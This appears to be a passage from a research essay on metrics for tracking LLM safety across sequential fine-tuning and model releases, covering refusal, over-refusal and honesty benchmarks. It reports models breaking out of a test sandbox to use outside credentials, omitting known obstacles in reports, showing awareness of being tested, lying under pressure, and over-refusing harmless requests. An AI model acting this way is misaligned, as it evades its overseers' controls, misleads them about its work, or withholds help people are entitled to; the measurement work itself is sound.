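Sequences that ended with science questions had the highest final ASR. On Llama, science questions raised ASR only to 10.4% when they came first, but ASR averaged 47.7% when they came last. These differences between orders are much larger than those between repeated runs. Three runs of O1 with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on Mistral and 2.5 on Llama.

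Mistral's results for O2 show what the choice of reference does. The final model's safe response rate is 100 − 57.9 = 42.1%.

| Reference | Safe response rate of the reference | Change at M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, M0 | 47.9% | −5.8 points |
| After the first task, M1 | 34.6% | +7.5 points |
| Previous stage, M2 | 27.1% | +15.0 points |
| Best so far (M0) | 47.9% | −5.8 points |
| Fixed threshold of 95% | not applicable | −52.9 points |

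Measured against M1 or M2, backward transfer for safety is positive. The usual form of FM, which leaves out M0, also shows an improvement, at −7.5 points. But the final model gave harmful answers to 139 of the 240 requests, compared with 125 for the released model. This difference is not far outside the sampling error, so the loss since release is uncertain in this sequence. In each of the other 11 sequences, the loss was at least 10.4 points.

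O2 is not unusual. The final model was less safe than M0 in all 12 sequences, but it was safer than M1 in four of them and safer than the previous stage in six. The choice of reference still matters after averaging over the six orders, where Mistral's final safe response rate was 2.1 points above the previous stage's and 16.6 points below the released model's.

Using the previous stage as the reference still helps locate where the damage happened. In O2, Mistral's safe response rate fell by 13.3 points during science questions and by another 7.5 during news summaries, then rose by 15.0 during code. A developer deciding which dataset to filter needs these three changes, not just the total of −5.8.

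### Staying close to a flawed model

Measuring against M0 also has a weakness because M0 may not be safe, as the results for the protective methods in the same experiment show. The table gives the final ASR averaged over O1 to O3.

| Condition | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, M0 | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6% | 38.3% |
| Experience replay | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Logit distillation | 46.7% | 4.9% |
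| Both | 7.1% | 1.4% |

Logit distillation kept both models close to where they started. On Mistral it improved the safe response rate by 5.4 points, so any metric with M0 as its reference would show no loss of safety. But the model still answered nearly half of the harmful requests harmfully, as the released Mistral had. Of the harmful requests, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had stored only those that M0 already refused. Copying M0's outputs on these could preserve existing refusals, but it probably taught the model little about the harmful requests that M0 answers.

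Measures of distance from M0 also have no sign, so they don't distinguish improvement from degradation. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tracked the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. For Mistral, they measured its cosine similarity to the same direction in M0, where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.976 after distillation, 0.737 after plain fine-tuning and 0.718 after experience replay. Plain fine-tuning and replay moved the direction about equally far, but ASR was 69.6% after plain fine-tuning and 1.0% after replay. Ranking the conditions by closeness to M0 would put replay last, although it produced the safest model.

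Llama is the easier case for ASR, because its released version rarely answered harmful requests and distillation preserved that. Distillation also preserved Llama's tendency to refuse many harmless requests. A comparison with M0 shows only whether training changed a behaviour, so it needs a fixed threshold to show whether the behaviour was good enough to keep.

### Comparing each release with the one before

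Developers who update a model regularly often compare each release with the one before it. Suppose a developer accepts a new release if its safe response rate is at most two points below the previous release's, and the first seven releases score as follows.

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe response rate | 96.0% | 94.5% | 93.0% | 91.5% | 90.0% | 88.5% | 87.0% |
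| Change from predecessor | | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Change from release 1 | | −1.5 | −3.0 | −4.5 | −6.0 | −7.5 | −9.0 |

Every release passes, but ASR rises from 4% to 13% by the seventh, so the model gives more than three times as many harmful answers as the first release did. If the same two-point rule had used release 1 as a fixed reference, release 3 would have failed.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, works out a remedy for AI agents that modify their own prompts, memory and tools. Improvements are measured against the current version, but every protected capability is measured against a fixed reference. An update passes only if the lower confidence bound on the difference is above −ε, where ε is the largest loss that the developer will tolerate. Replacing the reference itself requires a "bridge test",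 which compares the new reference with the old one on fresh data and has its own tolerance ρ. After K replacements, a version A that passes its test satisfies

Q(A) − Q(first reference) ≥ −(ε + the sum of the K bridge tolerances),

where Q is the score on the protected capability. With ε at two points and three replacements at one point each, the model can be at most five points below the first reference. Comparing each release with its predecessor amounts to replacing the reference every time. In the example above, the rule would have allowed a loss of 12 points over six updates.

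Lonkar's guarantee requires many prompts because its confidence bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which makes few assumptions about the scores and is therefore conservative. With 240 prompts and a 5% error rate for a single test, the bound lies 15.8 points below the observed difference. Narrowing that gap to two points takes about 15,000 prompts, before any allowance for errors by the judge. Other statistical methods need fewer prompts when most outcomes stay the same, but an observed loss of 1.5 points on a few hundred prompts is weak evidence that the true loss is below two points. Lonkar supports the method with proofs and a simulation but has not tested it on a real agent.

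In the simulation, each campaign had ten candidate updates, some of them harmful. When the judge overrated the updates by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a version of the procedure that trusted the judge accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. The full procedure, which checks the judge against a more trusted method for every candidate, accepted no harmful updates.

Judges also change between releases. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer language models as essay graders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, about two thirds of a rubric step on each of five criteria. Sonnet 4.5 had graded 45 points higher than Sonnet 4. If a developer graded the released model with an older judge and the latest model with a newer one, a shift like this would appear as a gain or loss in alignment. A developer who has kept M0's answers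 can fix this with little extra work by grading both sets with the current judge.

M0 can become unavailable when someone else hosts the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider keeps the model but changes its safety filters or default settings, from product drift, in which the provider replaces the model or redirects requests to another one. After either change, the old test result no longer describes the model in use, and nothing in the result shows that it is out of date. Even with open weights, the experimenter has to record the exact version. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not do this for the model that filtered their stored examples, and they note that others can't regenerate the set exactly.

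### References in the 2026 system cards

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and risks. The 2026 cards from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly compare the new model's behaviour with an earlier model's and add an absolute judgement about overall risk.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares its safety results with those of Claude Opus 5. Opus 5.5 responded harmlessly to a slightly smaller share of single harmful requests, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. The summary calls overall performance "broadly comparable". Small losses like these could add up over several releases, and a reader needs scores from older models to see whether they do.

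The absolute judgements do not always match the comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low, and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The reference model is also not always the direct predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, argues partly from a comparison with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic had already judged to pose very low risk.

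For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote its alignment argument as a set of changes to an existing one. The original, set out in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has eight main claims, and one of its supporting claims rests on experience with earlier Anthropic models. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic treats five of the eight claims as unchanged. Stronger capabilities weaken parts of the other three, but not enough to alter the conclusions. thezvi accepts this for now but warns that Anthropic may keep relying on the argument after it stops being credible, "as each marginal change is written off". The arithmetic in the seven-release example applies here too, except that nobody has put a number on the tolerance. If later cards keep the August report as their baseline, the losses will at least stay visible.

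Anthropic tested several models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment that the model is not supposed to leave. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox: 39% for Mythos 5, 21% for Mythos 5.1, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The rate for Mythos 5.2 is almost 18 percentage points lower than for Mythos 5.1 but only 0.2 points lower than for Opus 5.5, so the choice of reference model greatly changes the apparent improvement. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being tested, which makes all of these comparisons harder to trust.

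The same difficulty affects OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which uses GPT-6 Astra as its reference. Passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* report similar results on most alignment tests, but say the models more often omitted known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. The review argues that similar scores therefore mean lost ground, because the tests become more misleading and the challenge grows with each model. That warning seems right, but it does not show how much ground was lost.

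Fixed thresholds avoid a moving baseline only if the developer keeps them unchanged and says in advance what result would cross them. The thresholds in these cards mostly concern dangerous capabilities, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cybersecurity. The August *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, so thresholds can change too.

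### When the developer meant to change the behaviour

All of these comparisons assume that the old behaviour was right, but sometimes the developer changed it on purpose. Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, has safety classifiers that block high-risk requests. In early testing they blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's did, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If Fable 5.1's block rate were the reference, more than half of the protection would seem to be gone. The block rate alone cannot show whether the requests no longer blocked were harmless or real threats, so Anthropic's claim depends on separate tests against harmful use.

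A change in what counts as good behaviour causes the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on harmful requests under the heading "safe completions", an approach that trains a model to give whatever help it safely can instead of refusing outright. A model that had learned this well would score badly if its refusal rate were compared with an older model's.

The developer can handle this by sorting the test prompts by whether the intended behaviour has changed. Suppose a test has 200 prompts, and under a new policy the model should now answer 50 of them.

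| Prompts | M0 refuses | Later model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy unchanged (150) | 142 | 140 |
| Policy changed (50) | 48 | 10 |
| All (200) | 190 | 150 |

The overall refusal rate falls from 95% to 75%, mostly because of 50 prompts where refusal is no longer wanted. On the other 150 prompts, the rate falls only from 94.7% to 93.3%. On the 50, the later model follows the new policy in 40 cases and M0 in 2, so M0 is no longer a sensible target for those prompts. A fixed requirement, such as a minimum share of helpful and harmless answers, can replace it.

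*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple way to find prompts that need this kind of attention, by measuring how often two consecutive versions of a system produce different outcomes, such as answering or abstaining, for the same request. A difference marks the request for inspection but doesn't count as a failure, since the new outcome may be better. The measure misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same.

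Lonkar's bound on accumulated losses does not hold across a change of policy, because it requires the same score and the same kind of test data throughout. The developer has to run M0 on the revised test and start a new series from that result. The developer also has to fix the list of changed prompts before anyone sees the new model's answers. Otherwise the developer can explain away any lost refusal by claiming that the new policy no longer required it.

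## Peaks, areas and worst points

A comparison with a reference checkpoint uses only two points on the training path. Two models can start from the same release and end with the same safe response rate even though one gave far more harmful answers in between. FM and learning curve area (LCA) both use more of the path than BWT does, but both need changes before they work for refusal.

### Why learning curve area does not carry over

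On a new task, the learning curve starts low and rises, so a large LCA means fast learning. A released model's refusal score starts high, and code and medical training data contain nothing that teaches refusal, so the curve usually falls.

The formula still gives a number, but the result is harder to interpret. Suppose a model's safe response rate is 95% at release and 90%, 80% and 75% after the first three batches of code training. Its LCA(3) is 85%, the same as that of a model that starts at 85% and stays there. This ambiguity matters less for new tasks, where competing models usually start from similar low scores.

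The window is also short, only a hundred examples in the A-GEM experiments, while most safety studies fine-tune on thousands. An early window can capture a sudden loss, but the score at the end of the window shows it more clearly than an average that includes the starting score.

LCA suits a model that is relearning to refuse. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes a protective method that briefly retrains a model on safety examples when its refusal rate drops too far. In its results, 100 steps of this repair recovered 1.9 points of safety, 200 steps recovered 2.7 and 400 steps about 2.9. These results form a rising learning curve, and the area under it would show how quickly safety comes back.

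### The trajectory average

The nearest useful quantity for a property the model already has is the trajectory average, the mean of its score over all checkpoints after release:

trajectory average = 1/K × the sum of S_k over k = 1, …, K,

where S_k is the safe response rate of checkpoint Mk. Subtracting the released model's score S_0 turns it into an average change since release.

The plain average treats every checkpoint as equally important, which is rarely true. One may have served customers for a year and another for a week. The weighted version is

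weighted trajectory average = (the sum of w_k × S_k) / (the sum of w_k),

where w_k is the number of days that checkpoint k was in use or the number of requests it received. A checkpoint that nobody used gets a weight of zero. If w_k counts harmful requests, then multiplying each w_k by that checkpoint's ASR and adding up the results estimates how many harmful answers the models gave, provided that the test prompts resemble the real requests.

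Two of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral sequences, O2 (science, news, code) and O6 (science, code, news), show how much the results depend on the choice of summary measure.

| ASR on Mistral | O2 | O6 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, M2, M3 | 65.4, 72.9, 57.9 | 65.4, 62.5, 62.5 | |
| Final checkpoint | **57.9** | 62.5 | How unsafe is the model that people will use from now on? |
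| Trajectory average | 65.4 | **63.5** | How often did the models answer harmfully, if each had equal use? |
| Worst checkpoint | 72.9 | **65.4** | How unsafe was the model at its worst saved checkpoint? |

O2 does better than O6 on the final score and worse on the other two. Weighting the average by use can reverse its result. If M1 and M2 each served for one month and M3 for ten, the weighted ASR would be 59.8% for O2 and 62.7% for O6. O2 has the lower weighted ASR whenever M3 gets more than about 2.3 times as much use as M2.

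The worst checkpoint matters most when later improvement cannot undo the damage. A developer who publishes model weights cannot recall them, so a bad M2 stays in circulation after a better M3 appears. If a company releases only M3, the worst intermediate checkpoint matters little to anyone outside the company.

The evidence that O2 ends up safer than O6 is weak. O2's final model gave harmful answers to 139 of 240 requests and O6's to 150, a gap of about one standard error. The 1.9-point gap in the trajectory average is also about one standard error. Only the 25-request difference at M2 is clearly larger than sampling noise.

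Across the six Mistral orders, the final ASR ranges from 57.9% to 76.2%, but the trajectory average ranges only from 63.5% to 70.4%. O5 (news, science, code) ranks third on the final score and last on the average. On Llama, O2 had a lower final, average and worst ASR than O6, so the choice of summary would not have changed how the two compare.

### What an average loss per stage hides

Some papers summarise a path by its average loss per stage, which is the first score minus the last, divided by the number of stages. The scores in between do not affect this average, although it appears to describe the whole path.

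Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, with 5,000 examples for each, and later extended the sequence to finance and science. The safety score is the mean of three percentages: the refusal rate on 200 HarmBench requests, the TruthfulQA score, and 100 minus the score on BBQ, a test of social bias. The table shows results for plain fine-tuning with LoRA adapters. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

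| After | Safety score | Loss in points | Loss as a share of the previous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 91.4 | | |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 13.1 | 14% |
| Law | 61.5 | 16.8 | 21% |
| Code | 43.6 | 17.9 | 29% |
| Finance | 32.7 | 10.9 | 25% |
| Science | 24.9 | 7.8 | 24% |

The average loss over the first three stages is 15.9 points, which doesn't show that each stage did more damage than the one before. That increase is the paper's main reason for calling the erosion compounding. In each of the last two stages, the model lost about a quarter of its remaining score, so the drop in the average to 13.3 points over five stages isn't good evidence that the model was becoming more stable. Guo and colleagues attribute the slower fall in points to the refusal rate approaching a floor.

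That explanation covers only refusal, which makes up a third of the score, and even a collapse from 100% to 0% would remove only 33.3 points. The loss over the first three stages is 47.8 points, so at least 14.5 came from truthfulness or bias. The starting score of 91.4 is also surprisingly high. Even with perfect refusal and no measured bias, it requires at least 74.2% on TruthfulQA. The loss per stage would be much easier to interpret if it were reported separately for each of the three tests.

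A trajectory average would also make this model look better than it is. The average over the first three stages is 61.1, while the current score is 43.6, because the average includes earlier, better checkpoints. When a score falls steadily, the final checkpoint is also the worst one, and a developer deciding whether to keep a model in service should look at that checkpoint's score.

Guo and colleagues aim to keep the safety score from dropping more than a small fraction below the released model's at any checkpoint. Their method approximates this by testing refusal after each domain and starting repair training if the refusal rate is more than 5% below the original. With the full method, the model's safety scores were 89.8, 87.1 and 85.2. The last is 93.2% of the starting score, so the combined score fell by more than 5%, but the monitor seldom triggered a repair. The monitor tests only refusal,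 so it cannot detect a loss of truthfulness.

### The spread around a checkpoint average

The averaged ASRs in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* are simple averages over the trajectory, and their spread differs a lot between methods. On LLaMA-3.1 the standard deviation was 22.5 points for plain fine-tuning, 11.8 for elastic weight consolidation and 28.0 for O-LoRA, whose average ASR was only 23.3%.

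The figure for plain fine-tuning is what would result if ASR were about 22% at half the checkpoints and 67% at the other half. The paper's explanation is that the stages differ, which can be right only if the standard deviation was calculated from the results of all the stages together. The table's caption, however, describes it as a spread over three runs. Averaging the four stages within each run first would have removed most of the variation between stages.

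If the spread does come from the stages, it is not an error bar for the average. Overlapping ranges for two methods do not show that the methods are equally safe, because both may do badly at the same stage. Comparing the methods stage by stage would be a better test, but the paper gives no ASR for individual stages. Readers therefore cannot tell whether ASR rose, fell or peaked in the middle, since the average and spread of four values are the same in any order.

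The O-LoRA result is the most worrying of these. Its standard deviation is larger than its average, and because attack success rate (ASR) cannot be negative, this suggests that most checkpoints were fairly safe and a few were very unsafe. Elastic weight consolidation had a much higher average ASR but a narrower spread, so O-LoRA's worst checkpoint could still be the less safe of the two.

### How a maximum turns noise into forgetting

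Every score is an estimate from a limited number of prompts, and the maximum in FM tends to pick out scores that are too high by chance. The current score has no such upward bias, so FM tends to show forgetting even when the model has not changed.

The size of this bias is easy to work out. Suppose the true safe response rate is 90% at every checkpoint, and the experimenter tests each one with 240 new prompts. The standard error of one score is

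√(0.9 × 0.1 / 240) = 0.019, or 1.9 points.

The highest of four independent, normally distributed values lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above their mean. The best of four earlier checkpoints will therefore score about 92% on average, while the current one averages 90%. FM is then about 2 points, even though underlying performance has not declined.

The expected false forgetting is about c × √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true rate, n is the number of prompts and c is a factor that grows with the number of earlier checkpoints. The value of c is 0 for one checkpoint, 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. With ten earlier checkpoints, the false loss in the example is 3 points. If a developer plotted FM after every update, a stable model would appear to get slowly worse. BWT and the Safety Delta do not have this problem because their reference is fixed in advance.

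Reusing the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces the bias. Part of the error in a score comes from the choice of prompts. With a fixed set, this part is the same every time, so it cancels in the subtraction. The variation in the model's answers and the judge's labels remains. Suppose the model always refuses 200 of the 240 prompts, always answers 8 harmfully and is equally likely to do either on the other 32. The true safe rate is still 90%, but only the 32 uncertain prompts vary between tests. The bias with four earlier checkpoints falls from 2.0 points to about 1.2. If the model and the judge gave the same output every time, the bias would be zero.

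A large real loss also shrinks the bias. If M0 scores 95% and every later model about 60%, M0 will almost always have the highest score, so chance has little influence on which checkpoint FM selects. The bias is therefore largest when safety hardly changes, which is when researchers compare protective methods by a point or two. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report task forgetting of this size, with average drops from peak to final score of at most 1.2 points with replay and 2.3 without it.

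An experimenter can avoid the problem by splitting the prompts, using one half to find the best earlier checkpoint and the other half to compare that checkpoint with the current model. If nothing has changed, the expected difference is zero. However, the comparison is noisier, and the first half will sometimes pick a checkpoint that is not really the best, which makes a real loss look slightly smaller. Testing with more prompts also helps, but in the example, reducing the bias to half a point takes about 3,800 new prompts per checkpoint.

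Worst-checkpoint scores are biased in the opposite direction for the same reason. In the example, the lowest of four noisy scores would average 88%, two points below the true score. This effect may have inflated the 72.9% peak in O2.

### Dips between checkpoints

If a score falls and then recovers, comparing its first and last values won't show the drop. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Qwen2.5 scored 67.1% on school mathematics just after plain fine-tuning on it, 55.3% after training on medical questions and 64.5% after reading comprehension. BWT over the tasks was −1.7 points, but the largest drop from one stage to the next was 11.8 points. When the same model trained on randomly chosen examples, BWT was +0.4, but the largest drop was still 10.6 points, partly because accuracy fell to 40.9% in one of the three runs.

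These dips lasted a whole stage, so tests at the end of each stage found them. Finding shorter dips requires more frequent tests. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, trained image classifiers with experience replay and tested them after every weight update. Accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply when a new task began and then partly recovered, a pattern they named the stability gap.

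Their main metric, min-ACC, averages the lowest accuracy on each old task in any test since the model learned it. On handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each, min-ACC was 73.0% with a test after every update, 77.4% with a test after every tenth, and 91.3% with a test after every hundredth, at which point the results no longer showed the dip. In a version where the model saw each example only once, average forgetting between task ends was 5 points, while accuracy fell by almost 40 points within ten updates.

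Tasks that differ more produce deeper dips in accuracy. When De Lange and colleagues increased the rotation between successive digit tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, min-ACC fell from 94.3% to 69.2%, while final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 points.

The cause, in their analysis, is that replay has almost no effect in the first few updates. The model already fits the stored examples, so their gradients are close to zero and the new task determines almost all of the change in the weights. As performance on the old tasks drops, the gradients from the stored examples grow and the model relearns those tasks. Distillation and elastic weight consolidation have a similar weakness because they penalize change from the earlier model, and at the first update of a new task the model has not yet changed.

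Alignment researchers use the same methods to protect refusal, so a dip in refusal early in each new task is plausible. The experiments don't establish that this happens, because they used small networks and mostly image data, and a large language model fine-tuned with adapters may change more gradually. The safety studies in this section tested refusal only after whole stages, so they would have missed a brief dip. Finding one would help show whether replay preserves refusal or teaches it again, since a sharp fall followed by recovery would point to relearning.

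A dip during training matters if the system keeps learning while people use it or if the run stops early, but it harms nobody if the developer releases only finished checkpoints. De Lange and colleagues also warn that an attacker who controls the incoming data could cause a temporary collapse in performance by suddenly changing the task.

*Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) divides the largest drop on an old task by the model's accuracy before the new task began, to allow a fair comparison with models that start with low accuracy and so have little to lose. This can be misleading for safety. A fall in the safe response rate from 95% to 85% is a relative loss of 11%, and a fall from 40% to 30% is a relative loss of 25%. But the first model's ASR has tripled, from 5% to 15%, while the second's has risen only from 60% to 70%. Reporting the drop in points and the lowest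 score reached is less likely to mislead.

Frequent safety tests take a lot of compute because the model has to write an answer to every prompt and a judge has to label it. Testing with 240 prompts after each of the 936 updates in a plain fine-tuning stage by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado would require about 225,000 answers per task, while testing every hundred updates would require about 2,200. Since the dips in the image experiments began right after a task change, testing often during the first hundred updates and rarely after that could catch similar dips with fewer answers than testing after every update.

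Cutting the number of prompts instead makes the worst point less reliable. On the digit tasks, the largest fall within a hundred updates averaged 20.8 points with the full test sets, 21.2 with 1,000 test images per task, and 27.8 with 100. Frequent testing with few prompts makes an extreme score more likely to occur by chance, so an apparent dip in refusal needs a second test on fresh prompts before anyone treats it as real.

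## Refusal, honesty and values taken one by one

Every metric that summarizes a training path treats a higher score as better. For an alignment property, someone first has to decide what the correct answer is and whether a higher score after later training is desirable.

### Refusal has a target, not a direction

A model's ideal refusal rate is 100% on harmful prompts and 0% on harmless ones. The safe response rate covers only the harmful prompts, so the experimenter can pair it with the harmless answer rate, which is 100% minus the over-refusal rate.

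Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested their final models for both kinds of failure. For over-refusal, they used 500 prompts from OR-Bench-hard and the 250 easier prompts in XSTest. The table gives the change in points since release, averaged over three task orders. This is BWT with M0 as the reference checkpoint.

| Model and training | Safe response rate | Harmless answer rate, OR-Bench-hard | Harmless answer rate, XSTest |
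|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, plain fine-tuning | −17.5 | +9.1 | +2.0 |
| Mistral, experience replay | +51.1 | −53.4 | −23.2 |
| Mistral, logit distillation | +5.4 | −5.1 | −3.1 |
| Mistral, both | +45.0 | −47.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama, plain fine-tuning | −32.5 | +61.3 | +1.3 |
| Llama, experience replay | +4.6 | −4.8 | −20.1 |
| Llama, logit distillation | +0.9 | −2.5 | +0.3 |
| Llama, both | +4.4 | +0.1 | −5.7 |

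Judged by the first column alone, experience replay gave Mistral a very large positive backward transfer, but the final model refused two out of three harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard. The first two columns have opposite signs in seven of the eight rows, which suggests that training mostly changed how readily the models refused any request, rather than how well they separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

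Llama's plain fine-tuning is harder to judge. The rise in the model's ASR would count as a clear loss under BWT, but its over-refusal on the hard prompts fell from 72.4% to 11.1% over the same training. A developer who thought the released Llama refused far too much would want some of that drop, though probably not if it came with that rise in ASR.

Replay on Llama appears to do almost no harm on OR-Bench-hard because the released model already refused most of the prompts and had little room to get worse. On XSTest, where the released model refused few prompts, the loss was 20.1 points. A useful test leaves the released model room to get better or worse.

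Developers can also choose how to balance over-refusal against attack success. For the combined method on Mistral, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cut the share of harmful requests among the stored examples from 70% to 50%. In one task order, over-refusal on the hard prompts fell from 58.8% to 48.0% and ASR rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In another, over-refusal fell from 64.6% to 50.0% and ASR rose only from 6.7% to 7.9%. BWT cannot show which of these models is better, because that depends on how much the developer minds each failure.

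FM can also count the correction of over-refusal as forgetting. Suppose the safe response rate is 95% for M0, 99% for M1 and 95% for M2, while the harmless answer rate is 90%, 40% and 88%. Even with M0 included, FM on the safe response rate uses M1 as the best checkpoint and gives four points of forgetting, although M1 refused most harmless requests and developers would not want to return to it.

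Following both scores along the path requires running both tests at every checkpoint. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured over-refusal only for M0 and M3, so nobody can compute FM or a trajectory average for it from their results. The missing tests would have needed 750 more answers per checkpoint.

A high refusal score also does not show that the original refusal behaviour survived. In one experiment, erasing each model's refusal direction from its internal activations removed 71% of Llama's refusals after logit distillation but only 6% after replay, although both models had refused at least 98% of the harmful prompts beforehand. Replay seems to have taught Llama a different way to refuse. BWT on the safe response rate would give the two models nearly the same result.

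### Honesty is not accuracy

Honesty is agreement between what a model says and what it believes, while accuracy is agreement between its beliefs and the facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction and defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model intends the listener to accept as true. A model that believes an outdated figure and repeats it is inaccurate but honest.

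Whether language models believe anything is disputed. Ren and colleagues' working definition of a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions, when nothing in the prompt rewards a false answer.

Truthfulness tests such as TruthfulQA compare a model's statements directly with the truth, so the score can change when either honesty or knowledge changes. On a hypothetical 100-question test, for example, a model could learn new facts but contradict ten of its correct beliefs, or it could learn some outdated facts and report them sincerely.

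| Model | Correct beliefs | True answers | Answers that match its belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Later model that learned facts and began to lie | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| Later model that learned outdated facts | 60 | 60 | 100 |

Measured against the released model, BWT on the true answers is 0 for the model that began to lie and −10 for the one that stayed honest. Ordinary fine-tuning makes such cases likely, because a company that trains a model on medical or legal texts usually wants to change what the model believes.

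Ren and colleagues compared 27 models and found that accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). On TruthfulQA, scores first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated common misconceptions more often, and then rose in still larger models. A higher TruthfulQA score may therefore show only that a model knows more.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* treats TruthfulQA as a measure of alignment, but also describes the scores as factual accuracy. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients gave TruthfulQA scores four to eight points higher than training on examples with gradients near the median. The test cannot show whether that gap came from better-preserved honesty, better-preserved knowledge or both.

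### How MASK measures belief separately

The MASK benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are held back to detect models that have trained on the public ones. Each example concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a pressure prompt, which people wrote to give it a reason to state something false. It might have to write a press statement for a client who would prefer a different figure.
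2. The model answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two indirect questions about related details.
3. A judge model converts each answer into a value for the proposition, or marks it as giving no clear value.
4. A program compares the value from the pressured answer with the value from the neutral ones. A mismatch counts as a lie. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model has "no belief" on that example, and if the pressured answer commits to nothing, it counts as evasive.

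The honesty score is 1 − P(Lie), where P(Lie) is the share of examples on which the model lies. A separate accuracy score compares the neutral answers with the truth. Among ten models from early 2025 or before, P(Lie) ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These figures are too old to describe current models.

The benchmark's automatic labels are good but not exact, agreeing with Ren and colleagues' hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. When they asked GPT-4o, outside the pressured role, whether it had lied, its answers matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. As with ASR, a difference of a few points between two checkpoints may come from the judge, so it is weak evidence of a change in honesty.

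To fill a score matrix, the experimenter has to repeat both the neutral questions and the pressure prompts at every checkpoint. If M0's beliefs were kept as a fixed answer key, a later model that had learned a corrected poverty figure and reported it under pressure would be scored as lying. A model that had learned the correction but repeated the old figure under pressure would be scored as honest. Each yes-or-no proposition needs about six answers and each numerical one about four, so the whole benchmark takes up to 9,000 answers per checkpoint, plus the judge's labels.

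*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six kinds of MASK prompt, one of which gives the model the relevant facts privately in its system prompt and encourages it to tell the user a false story. Since the facts are in the prompt, the experimenter does not need to test what the model believes, and later training cannot make the facts out of date. These prompts suit a study with many checkpoints, although they cover only one way of lying.

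The scoring rule also does not count evasive answers or missing beliefs as lies, so the honesty score can rise while honest answers become rarer.

| Checkpoint | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| M3 | 25% | 35% | 40% | 65% |

BWT would show a gain of five points, even though the share of honest answers fell by 15 points and, among the examples where the model had a belief and committed to an answer, lies rose from 50% to 58%. This could easily happen. Ren and colleagues found that smaller models fail the consistency checks more often, so training that damages general ability might also leave a model with fewer consistent beliefs and a better honesty score. The experimenter should report all the shares along with the score.

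### Honesty before and after fine-tuning

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on code, mathematics or medical advice. Each dataset had correct, subtly wrong and severely wrong versions. On the MASK prompts that provide the facts, the model scored 56.9 for honesty after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. For medical advice, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. On prompts that ask for disinformation, however, training on wrong mathematics raised the honesty score.

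They also used DeceptionBench, which counts an answer as deceptive if the model's written reasoning agrees with its belief but its final answer contradicts that belief. The released model's deception rate was 26.9% before fine-tuning.

| Training data | Correct | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
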